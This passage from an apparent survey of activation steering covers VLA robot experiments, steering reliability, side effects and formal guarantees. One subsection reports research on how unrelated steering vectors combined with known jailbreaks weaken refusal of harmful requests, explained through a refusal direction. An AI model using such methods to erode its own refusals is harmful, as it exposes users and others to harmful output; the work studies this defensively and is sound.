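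They tested this on OpenVLA with ten long tasks from LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with a "fast" cluster than with a "slow" one, and 148.5% further in the most favourable setting. But the published effect sizes start slightly below zero, so the "fast" cluster apparently produced a little less movement in at least one setting. These figures measure distance, not whether the robot finished its task. "Up" clusters from the second half of the network had nearly as much effect as clusters from the whole network, while clusters from the first half had almost none.

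The physical tests used π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, on a UR5 industrial arm. The model could not do the tasks on this arm, so the team fine-tuned it on their own recordings. In 75 recordings, the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high level, always with the same instruction, so the model could learn all three heights without a label for any. Over ten runs, a "low" cluster of six value vectors produced the lowest lifts and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the instruction. Six random vectors had little effect. A "high" cluster also had little effect, perhaps because the model's usual lift was already high.

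In the speed experiment, the model computed steered actions, but the robot carried out only the unsteered ones so that all versions received the same images. The "slow" cluster reduced the predicted movements, and the "fast" cluster again gave results similar to no steering. This design compares individual predictions fairly but does not test closed-loop steering, because no steered action affected what the robot saw next.

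### Steering only when a reading is out of range

Fixing a unit's activity applies the same setting whether the arm is already slow or much too fast. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead estimate the feature first and edit only if the estimate lies outside a chosen range. Their "observer" is a linear probe on $x$, the average activation over all tokens at one layer:

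$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $\hat{y}$ might be an estimate of how high the arm will lift an object. If the range runs from $y_{\min}$ to $y_{\max}$, the "controller" adds

$$u = \begin{cases} \dfrac{y_{\max} - \hat{y}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w & \text{if } \hat{y} > y_{\max} \\[2ex] \dfrac{y_{\min} - \hat{y}}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w & \text{if } \hat{y} < y_{\min} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

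to the activation of every token at that layer. This is the smallest edit that brings the estimate to the edge of the range.

Suppose $w$ is (2, 0), $b$ is 0 and the range is 0 to 4. An activation of (3, 1) gives an estimate of 6, so the controller adds (−1, 0), and the new activation (2, 1) gives 4. An activation of (1.5, 3) gives 3, so the controller doesn't change it.

Observers estimated the robot's position well in all four VLAs tested, with $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00. Several of the models receive measurements of the robot's position as input, which makes this result less impressive. Estimates of the model's next action were worse, and their accuracy was roughly a third lower on recordings of real robots than on simulated data.

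The closed-loop tests used π0.5 in simulation and on an arm from DROID, a standard hardware set-up for robot research. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot did what the team wanted. "Fixed units" is the method of Häon and colleagues.

| Preferred behaviour | Runs per method | Unsteered | Prompt | Fixed units | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 100 | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
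| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 50 | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 50 | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 50 | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are large effects on robots that carried out the steered actions, and they are the best evidence so far that steering can select between actions a VLA can already perform. In the last two tests, the robot only had to pick up the object, not complete the blender or oven task.

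### Changing a motion's style or keeping it within a limit

A steered robot that takes the mug by its handle three times out of four is a clear improvement if the aim is to keep its gripper out of the coffee. The same rate would be far too low for a rule meant to prevent injuries, because such a rule has to hold in unusual runs too. Even after 50 correct choices in a row, the error rate could still be nearly 6%, and a kitchen robot might load a blender thousands of times.

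Buurmeijer and colleagues also tested height limits, which are closer to safety limits. In simulation, the robot had to keep its lift below 10 centimetres in one set of runs and above 20 centimetres in another. Steering greatly increased compliance with both limits, and the robot still completed most of its tasks. Prompts made little or no difference. Fixing units met the upper limit in about 74% of runs but never met the lower one. Generating 100 candidate chunks and choosing the most compliant left compliance below 10% and increased computing time by 583%, compared with about 1% for steering.

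Action clipping, a much older technique that changes the command after the model has produced it, also performed well. If a limiter caps a gripper's speed at 20 centimetres per second and the model commands 30, the motor receives 20, regardless of the model's activations. The arm may not follow its commands exactly, so engineers add a margin. For the lower lift limit, the team needed a 4-centimetre margin to make the arm start rising early enough.

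Clipping is better for limits on height, speed or force because it acts directly on those quantities. The controller's guarantee covers only the observer's estimate, which can be wrong about the arm. But a limiter that receives only coordinates can't tell a fork from a banana, so steering is useful for choosing between objects. An independent check on which object the gripper holds would still be wise, and the team says that the method does not guarantee safety.

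A vector's label also doesn't guarantee that steering with it is safe. Häon and colleagues used value vectors linked to the words "slow" and "safe" to slow the UR5, but they warn that a single cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". A robot that gets stuck while passing someone a hot pan could be dangerous.

### Does the robot follow its instructions?

A steering vector is unlikely to make a robot follow an instruction if the part that generates movement ignores instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* tests whether this happens in five VLAs, with more than 420,000 runs across all its experiments. Linear probes on the late layers identified the kind of prompt a model had received with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then removed the instruction and measured how often the robot still completed the task in LIBERO-Object, where the scenes give strong clues to the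 task, and in LIBERO-Goal, where they are ambiguous.

| Model | LIBERO-Object, with instruction | Without | LIBERO-Goal, with instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

The models use instructions mostly when the picture leaves the goal open. OpenVLA-OFT, a revised OpenVLA, hardly needs them when the scene suggests the goal. SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million weights, is an exception, since it never succeeded on LIBERO-Object without an instruction. Using an instruction also doesn't show that a model understands it. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. A probe can distinguish such a prompt from an ordinary one by the word "not" alone, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the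 model understands the prohibition.

Wulff and Cangelosi reached a compatible result with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both models' predicted actions changed strongly when the instruction said "left" instead of "right", but much less when it named an object that wasn't in the scene. The study used recorded data without running a robot, and it measures whether words influence the predicted action, not whether that influence is correct.

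The cross-model study also recorded the action expert's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced another. The resulting actions resembled the recorded task 99.6% of the time in π0.5, 57.0% in GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% in SmolVLA. A physical UR10e arm running π0.5 switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the team moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and closed on air or on the wrong block.

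The team concludes that the models store movements tied to fixed coordinates. For π0.5, the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the edit overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers, which comes close to replaying the recorded commands. Without the edit, the same arm went to the displaced object. The result is still a good warning that late edits can make a robot ignore the scene in front of it.

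By contrast, editing the VLM part at the positions normally occupied by the instruction restored the choice of goal in four of the five VLAs when no instruction was given. Random edits did not restore it. Engineers should probably start with the VLM part to change what a robot does, and with the action expert to change how it moves.

### Learning from a robot's own failures

Changing a robot's goal doesn't help if it already has the right goal but drops the bowl. VLAs often fail when objects or backgrounds differ from those in training, even by a few centimetres. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of this lost ability by comparing a robot's successful and failed attempts.

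For each task they collected up to ten successes and ten failures and trained linear classifiers to tell them apart from activations in π0.5's action expert. A failed attempt counted as failing only from the moment the gripper left the region that the successful attempts had covered. In each layer, they chose the action token whose classifier worked best on attempts held back for checking. They then edited that token's activation $r$ along the classifier's weight vector $w$:

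$$r' = r \pm \alpha\, \frac{\lVert r \rVert}{\lVert w \rVert}\, w$$

The fraction scales the edit to the size of the activation, so a strength $\alpha$ of 0.1 always moves the activation by a tenth of its length.

The team tested 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar layouts or backgrounds, with 150 runs per task for each method.

| Method | Average success | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 44.4% | 134 ms |
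| Best of 16 candidate chunks | 58.6% | 1,075 ms |
| Difference of averages | 62.6% | 136 ms |
| RoboIRS | 66.2% | 136 ms |

Steering in a random direction gave 44.0%, so the improvement depends on which direction is used. Twelve tasks improved, one stayed the same and two became slightly worse. The largest gain was on putting a bowl on a plate, from 32.7% to 96.7%. The team chose tasks on which the unsteered model succeeded between about 10% and 85% of the time, which excludes tasks where the model had no relevant ability for steering to recover.

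Against an unfamiliar background, a real robot arm removed a memory module from a circuit board in 22 of 50 attempts with steering, up from 12 without it. It pulled out a USB connector in 16 attempts, up from 6. Even with steering, the robot failed at both tasks more often than it succeeded.

In six of the 15 simulated tasks and both physical ones, the team added the vector $w$ rather than subtracting it, which is surprising because $w$ points towards failure. These include three of the four tasks with the biggest gains. The team's explanation is that $w$ represents some property the task needs in the right amount, and that a robot can have too little or too much of it. An engineer can't determine from the classifier whether to add or subtract $w$, and needs more trial runs to find out.

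A vector that helps on one task can also hurt on a closely related one. One vector helped the robot find a tin of alphabet soup after objects changed places. When the background changed instead, the same vector lowered the robot's success rate from 59.3% without steering to 46%. The robot had confused the soup with butter in the first setting, but confused it with salad dressing in the second.

### Feedback in models that also predict the future

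World-action models, which developers build on video generators, predict both what the cameras will see next and what the robot should do. RoboIRS raised the average success rate of one such model, Cosmos Policy, from 35.4% to 55.4% on eight simulated tasks.

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, took a different approach to the same kind of model. They ran each model on matched inputs with and without a disturbance: a turned camera, a shifted starting position for the gripper, or noise in the image. The average difference in activations gives a direction $v$ from disturbed to normal. Their method, WA-LQR, measures how far an activation falls short of its target along $v$ and decides how much of the gap to close at each layer. It chooses the edits $u_k$ that minimise

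$$\sum_{k} \left( z_k^{\top} Q\, z_k + u_k^{\top} R\, u_k \right)$$

where $z_k$ is the remaining gap at layer $k$, and $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties for leaving a gap and for making a large edit. (The full formula has a further penalty for the gap after the last layer.) The method also estimates how an edit at one layer carries through to the next. If only one layer remained, edits carried over unchanged and the two penalties were equal, the best edit would close half the gap. Closing all of it would cost more in editing than it saved.

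The table compares WA-LQR with adding a fixed vector. All the tests were in simulation.

| Model and disturbance | Unsteered | Fixed vector | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy, camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos Policy, gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos Policy, noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
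| LingBot-VA, camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA, gripper | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Steering helped most with image noise, where the simpler method did better than WA-LQR for Cosmos Policy. WA-LQR led by about ten points in the other Cosmos tests, but each figure has a standard error of around four points, so part of that lead could be chance. For Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT, the team chose groups of tasks whose activations responded to a disturbance in similar ways, so the averages don't describe all LIBERO tasks.

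LingBot-VA barely benefited from steering, and a fixed vector cut its success under noise by 21 points. The team had predicted poor results there because normal and disturbed activations were hard to separate with a flat boundary. Across models and tasks, steering helped more when the separation was better, so measuring separation is a useful check before trying an edit on a physical robot.

WA-LQR and the observer-and-controller method both take their feedback from the model's activations, not from measurements of the arm's position. If the model's representation of the scene is wrong, the controller can reach its target in the activations exactly while the gripper misses the bowl.

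### From laboratory arms to roads

The physical evidence comes from a few tasks in laboratories.

| Study | Physical robot | Runs with the chosen edit |
|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | UR5 arm | 10 each for "low" and "high" |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues | DROID arm | 50 for each of three tasks |
| *Not All Features Are Created Equal* | UR10e arm | 52, plus 50 with a displaced object |
| Lei and colleagues | Arm | 50 for each of two tasks |
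| Hong and colleagues | None | None |

These robots handled toys, mugs, bowls, blocks and computer parts. None of the studies put a steered robot into routine use in a factory, a hospital or a home, and none measured injuries or near misses.

None of these studies tested a steered model on a road vehicle either. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* lists the hardware in six other studies of VLA steering, all of which used robot arms or a simulator. Theodoridis and colleagues changed what VLMs wrote about images of driving scenes, but did not use the models to control a car.

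Some of these methods would be hard to use in road vehicles. RoboIRS needs failed attempts at each task, and while a dropped bowl is acceptable, a collision is not. A developer would have to collect the failures in a simulator and then show that the resulting vector still works with real cameras and traffic. That may be difficult, since a change of background was enough to make a helpful vector harmful in the soup example. A robot arm can also usually stop while someone works out what went wrong, but a car on a motorway can't always stop safely where it is.

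## How reliable is steering, and what else does it change?

Most of the systematic evidence on reliability and side effects comes from text-only language models. A VLM's language model works similarly, so these studies are a good guide to what can go wrong, but the exact rates they report may not apply to VLMs. They also can't show whether a steered VLM still describes images correctly.

### How an average hides reversed effects

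Suppose an engineer steers a model to admit when it can't tell what a photograph shows, then measures the probability of that admission on ten blurred photographs. It rises by 20 percentage points on seven of them and falls by 10 on the other three, so the average change is (7 × 20 − 3 × 10) / 10, or 11 points. Steering improved the average but made the model more likely to guess on three photographs. If those three are road scenes in fog, a wrong guess could injure someone.

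Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for such reversals in Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, two text-only models. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, and computed the vectors as differences of averages. For each question they measured

$$m = \text{score}(y_{+}) - \text{score}(y_{-})$$

where $y_{+}$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_{-}$ is the alternative. They repeated this at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on that question. Every behaviour had some questions like this, and for several behaviours they made up almost half of the set.

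The answer format explained part of the variation. Steering often worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", and for some behaviours it worked better towards one option letter (A or B) than the other. This happened even though the examples used to compute the vectors had balanced answers. Many VLM tests use the same formats, so researchers should check for this bias by swapping the option letters and rewording questions to reverse the right answer.

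The vectors also tended to work less well when the team added prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without those instructions. This is inconvenient because people often want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

### Why some vectors are more reliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar rate of reversals in Llama 2. Across 36 behaviours, steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Seven ways of writing the contrast prompts performed about equally well on average, although they could produce vectors that pointed in quite different directions.

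Agreement among the individual contrast examples predicted reliability better. Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2.5, 0), and every pair points roughly that way. Four other pairs might give (4, 0), (−2, 0), (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), but one pair points in the opposite direction and two are closer to perpendicular than parallel to it. The second average can still be added to activations, but it describes no consistent behaviour.

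Braun and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how closely each pair's difference agreed with the steering vector. Higher agreement was associated with larger effects and fewer reversals, as was better separation between the two groups of activations along the vector. These are correlations across behaviours in a single model, but both measures are easy to compute for a VLM before steering it. Hong and colleagues' robot tests showed the same pattern for separation.

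Even a consistent vector needs a suitable strength, which can differ between requests. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three text-only models with about 2 to 3 billion weights, using 50 prompts and 150 concepts that ranged from using emojis to sounding like a caring friend. Another language model judged each answer under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise.

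Steering succeeded in an average of only 11% to 23% of cases across all the strengths tested, depending on the model and method. These averages include strengths that were far too low or too high, so steering at a well-tuned strength should succeed more often. But the range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts, and somewhat between prompts, so no single strength suited them all.

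The team then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the first six tokens of an answer. The classifier compares activations with and without steering at several layers. On concepts that weren't in its training data, it achieved an average F1 score of around 0.7 across the three outcomes. This could save much of the computation of searching for a good steering strength. For a VLM, the training labels would need another outcome, because a fluent answer that expresses the right concept can still describe the picture incorrectly.

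### Effects on other behaviours

A steering vector that reliably produces the intended change can still alter other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours ranged from concise writing to the detection of harmful intent, and all the prompts were text.

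For each vector that reliably changed the behaviour it targeted, the team generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each behaviour, the team fitted a line to the scores against strength, then multiplied its slope by the width of the range of strengths over which the text remained usable.

Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so simply disturbing the model's internal representations doesn't explain these effects.

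Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. The study didn't test it on images, but it may well carry over to VLMs, since some VLM steering methods also shorten captions.

Many effects were asymmetric. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. In 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that affected each other significantly, the two effects went in opposite directions like this.

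These reversals are a problem for the common shortcut of comparing two steering vectors and expecting similar ones to have similar effects. The cosine similarity between vectors A and B is the same as between B and A, so it can't predict a positive effect one way and a negative effect the other. Plain cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements reached 23%.

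### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. They collected between about 1,300 and 2,000 unsteered answers from each model and used them to train two components. One is a matrix $W$ that predicts activations at a later layer from activations at the steered layer. The other is a set of linear probes, one per behaviour, that read the later layer. If $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$ and $r_j$ is the probe for behaviour $j$, the forecast is

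$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

Suppose $v_i$ is (1, 0) and $r_j$ is (0, 1). They are perpendicular, so their similarity is zero and the shortcut predicts no side effect. But if the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.5, −1), the forecast is −1, so steering towards behaviour $i$ should suppress behaviour $j$.

The team tested the forecast on behaviours whose measured side effects had not been used to build it. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction of change right in 68% to 78% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50% to 58%. The forecast was less useful for predicting size. Because some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering, a list of the most sensitive ones predicted the largest effects better than the forecast did.

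These tests covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours, out of 67, that the probes could recognise well. The scores come from a judge model. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but human raters reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of 15 main behaviours. The forecast is wrong about the direction of at least one in five of the effects it ranks highest, so it is best used to decide which side effects to test first.

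For a VLM, the list of behaviours would have to include visual ones, such as mentioning objects that aren't there or leaving out a medical finding. The forecast would then need probes that detect these errors in unsteered answers.

### Unrelated vectors can weaken refusal

Steering can accidentally change how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is one of its more serious side effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied vectors for traits that weren't explicitly about refusal to six text-only models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They then measured the attack success rate on a standard set of 100 harmful requests.

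For plainly worded requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When combined with simple, well-known jailbreaks, some vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50. A vector's name did not reliably predict its effect. For example, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made the models more likely to refuse.

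To explain this geometrically, the team computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests and compared each steering vector with it. If the refusal direction is (0, 1) and a vector for some other trait is (3, −1), most of that vector is unrelated to refusal, but adding it still moves every activation one unit away from refusal. Subtracting the part along the refusal direction leaves (3, 0), which should affect the trait without affecting refusal.

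For the type of attack that showed the clearest effect, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors changed attack success in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest model. Removing the overlapping part consistently reduced the vectors' influence on attack success, which is better evidence than the correlation alone that the overlap contributes to that influence.

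By contrast, Ong and colleagues found that similarity to the refusal direction did not predict how steering changed refusal in their three models. The two studies used different vectors, prompts and measures (successful attacks in one, refusal on a mixture of ordinary and borderline requests in the other), so both results could be right. Until someone resolves the difference, low similarity to the refusal direction is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

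Neither study included images, which already weaken refusal in many VLMs. Anyone who adds a vector to improve captions should therefore repeat the refusal tests with images, even if the vector seems unrelated to safety.

### Setting a limit on lost ability

Stronger steering usually does more damage, so an engineer can decide in advance how much damage is acceptable. Raj (2026) calls this trade-off a behaviour-capability frontier in *How Far Can You Steer?*. The study used difference-of-averages vectors for seven behaviours in four text-only models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

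Raj first chose the layer where steering had the most effect on each behaviour, then measured how each strength changed accuracy on three general tests. For test $k$, let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that change. The chosen strength gives the largest change in behaviour among those that satisfy

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \geq -\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss. Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 change the behaviour by 4, 9 and 14 points, and the worst plausible losses are 0.8, 2.5 and 6 points. With a limit of three points the rule selects a strength of 1, and with a limit of one point it selects 0.5. If no strength is acceptable, the rule leaves the model unsteered.

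Raj then held each setting fixed and tested it on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour in the intended direction and kept the loss within the limit on all three tests. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases with any steering | Passed on new questions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
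| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The average change in behaviour was almost the same on the new questions (12.4 points) as on those used for selection (12.5 points). Most failures at the strictest limit came from lost accuracy rather than from a smaller change in behaviour. Some of these failures may reflect wide confidence intervals rather than real damage, because it is hard to rule out a one-point loss with about 1,500 questions per test.

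The limit protects only the abilities covered by the tests it applies to. With the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which weren't among those tests, fell by an average of 10.2 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, but the average loss is large for settings that were supposed to be nearly harmless.

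The multiple-choice results didn't always carry over to free text either. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 4 on how strongly they showed three of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering against hallucination slightly increased it in free text. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and didn't check the judge against human ratings, so the increase may not be reliable. It is still a good reason to be cautious about VLM methods that reduce invented objects in yes-or-no questions but haven't been tested on full descriptions.

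Raj's procedure would work on a VLM with little change, but the protected tests would have to match what the model is used for. For a driving assistant, those tests might include recognising distant pedestrians and reading signs at night.

### What beating random vectors shows

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much random-vector controls can show. They used a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' mistakes, and scaled every vector so that each changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

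Random directions had 26.5% of the chosen vector's effect on average, while directions that partly resembled it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, had 73%. The usual control compares the vector only with random directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these are almost always nearly perpendicular to it, so the control rarely tests partly similar directions. If the vector has a larger effect than random directions do, direction matters, but many other directions might work nearly as well, including ones that represent a somewhat different concept.

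The team also made 320 control vectors from the same examples by reversing randomly chosen pairs before averaging. A quarter of these controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original vector, and four of the 320 had a larger effect than the original. The original vector therefore failed this stricter comparison by the team's preset standard. These comparisons cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the team analysed the similarities only after seeing the main results.

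In a different test that is easier to interpret, the team wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user had the fact wrong and one in which the user had it right. They applied vectors of this kind to Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the answers in two ways. Steering improved the score when the user was wrong in all four combinations of model and scoring method. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the vector seemed to make the model more likely to disagree with the user whether or not the user was right.

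The results differed when human raters judged free-text answers. Steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and no less often when the user was right. It made little difference to Qwen. Conclusions about what a vector does can therefore depend on how researchers score the answers.

The paired prompts would be easy to adapt for VLMs. If a vector is meant to stop a model from accepting a false claim about an X-ray, researchers should also test it with true claims about the same X-ray.

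### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

All these risks might be worth taking if steering controlled models better than the alternatives. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a large scale, using text-only Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each of hundreds of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they asked the model to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A judge model gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

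$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 combine to 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" in answer to every question.

Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method competitive with them was one that Wu and colleagues had designed themselves, which learns a vector from examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than simple differences of averages. But methods that read activations did best at detecting whether a concept was present, so the results favour using activations for monitoring more than for control.

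Later work has narrowed the gap. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a network to produce a steering vector from a written description, and it performed nearly as well as prompting on descriptions from its training data. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the poor result for sparse autoencoders. They report scores close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, when labelled examples are used to help select the features.

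Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked why prompting works better than a fixed vector. They ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas a fixed vector pushes equally at all of them. Their method imitates the prompt by making the strength depend on the activation:

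$$h' = h + \alpha\, \max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the edit adds $2\alpha v$ at the first token and nothing at the second. The best versions of this method reportedly compare favourably with prompting on AxBench. TLVS does something similar in VLMs.

Whether steering beats prompting also depends on the test. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench because its concepts come from sparse autoencoder features and are often very narrow, and because its prompts aren't designed to test particular concepts. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting did best on AxBench, but the paper's new steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. Prompting may be better at introducing a topic than at changing how a model behaves.

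AxBench measures few side effects, so a method can rank first while damaging abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address this with SteerScope, a suite of 15 measures that includes knowledge, mathematics, refusal, social bias and truthfulness. They tested 23 methods at a range of strengths on the two Gemma 2 models used in AxBench. No steering method made the models express the target concept more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects overall.

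Heyman and Vandeputte's method outscored prompting on the measures taken from AxBench but had larger side effects. The overall comparison weights eleven kinds of side effect equally, so an operator who cares mainly about one of them might rank the methods differently.

SteerScope also tests whether steering still works when the prompt is in another language (Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish). The table gives results for the 2-billion-weight model, with both measures on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2.

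| Method | Gain in concept, English | Gain in concept, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Steering with the difference-of-averages vector expressed the concept equally well in the other languages, but the answers lost more than twice as much relevance. A test that checked only for the concept would have missed that loss. A VLM's answers could lose relevance in the same way when the lighting or the camera changes, and many VLM studies use this simple kind of vector.

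The studies that compared steering with prompting in VLMs and robots had mixed results. None of them measured as many side effects as SteerScope does, so even where steering outperformed prompting, we don't know everything else it changed.

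## What can be guaranteed about a steered model?

Testing can show that a steered model did well on the tested inputs. A mathematical proof can also cover untested ones, and several steering papers include such proofs. These proofs are about the model's activations, but a hospital or a carmaker needs assurances about diagnoses or collisions.

### Activations, outputs and physical safety

Suppose a driver-assistance system uses a steered VLM to report pedestrians. A guarantee could make any of three claims:

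- **The activation satisfies a condition.** After the edit, a linear probe's score for "pedestrian" is at least 2.
- **The output has a property.** The model reports every pedestrian within 50 metres.
- **The physical system is safe.** The car does not hit anyone.

Meeting the condition on the activation doesn't ensure a correct report, because later layers may use information that the probe doesn't measure. Suppose the probe's score is the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation, but the model mentions a pedestrian only if the two coordinates add up to more than zero. The activation (0, −3) scores 0, so the edit raises the score to the required 2, which makes the activation (2, −3). The coordinates then add up to −1, so the model still doesn't mention the pedestrian.

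A correct report from the model doesn't ensure safety, because it may arrive too late or the road may be too icy for the car to stop. A car can also remain safe after a wrong report if a separate radar system applies the brakes. Physical safety therefore depends on the whole system, so an engineer needs more than the model's error rate to assess it.

### An exact bound on a probe's score

In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) use "control" only for edits that put activations in a specified range, not for edits that push them in a general direction. When a linear probe's estimate, such as the probability that a text is toxic, exceeds a limit, their method makes the smallest edit that brings the estimate back to that limit. Buurmeijer and colleagues later adapted this method for robots.

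The proof follows from substituting the edited activation into the probe's formula, so it needs no assumptions about the rest of the model but also can't establish anything about the text the model generates. According to Cheng and Amo Alonso, the bound carries over to the text if the probe gives every possible activation the same score that the finished text would get, but they say this rarely holds in practice.

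In tests on three text-only models, the probe scores fell in the chosen range every time, as the algebra requires. Stricter limits made toxic or negative text steadily less common, but even the strictest didn't eliminate it. Likewise, the steered robots took the preferred grasp in only about three-quarters of runs.

Unfamiliar inputs widened the gap between the probe's score and the output. When the method steered Gemma 2 from English to Spanish on text like the probes' training data, a language classifier gave the output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish. The average fell to 0.61 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 on computer code, and Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. Llama 3 and Mistral averaged 0.89 and 0.93 on code. The bound on the probe's score applies equally to all these cases, so an operator can't use it to predict which ones will fail.

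### Leaving harmless inputs unchanged

NullSteer, the method of Zhu and colleagues, guarantees something different: that steering leaves certain harmless inputs alone. It multiplies each activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result at strength $\lambda$:

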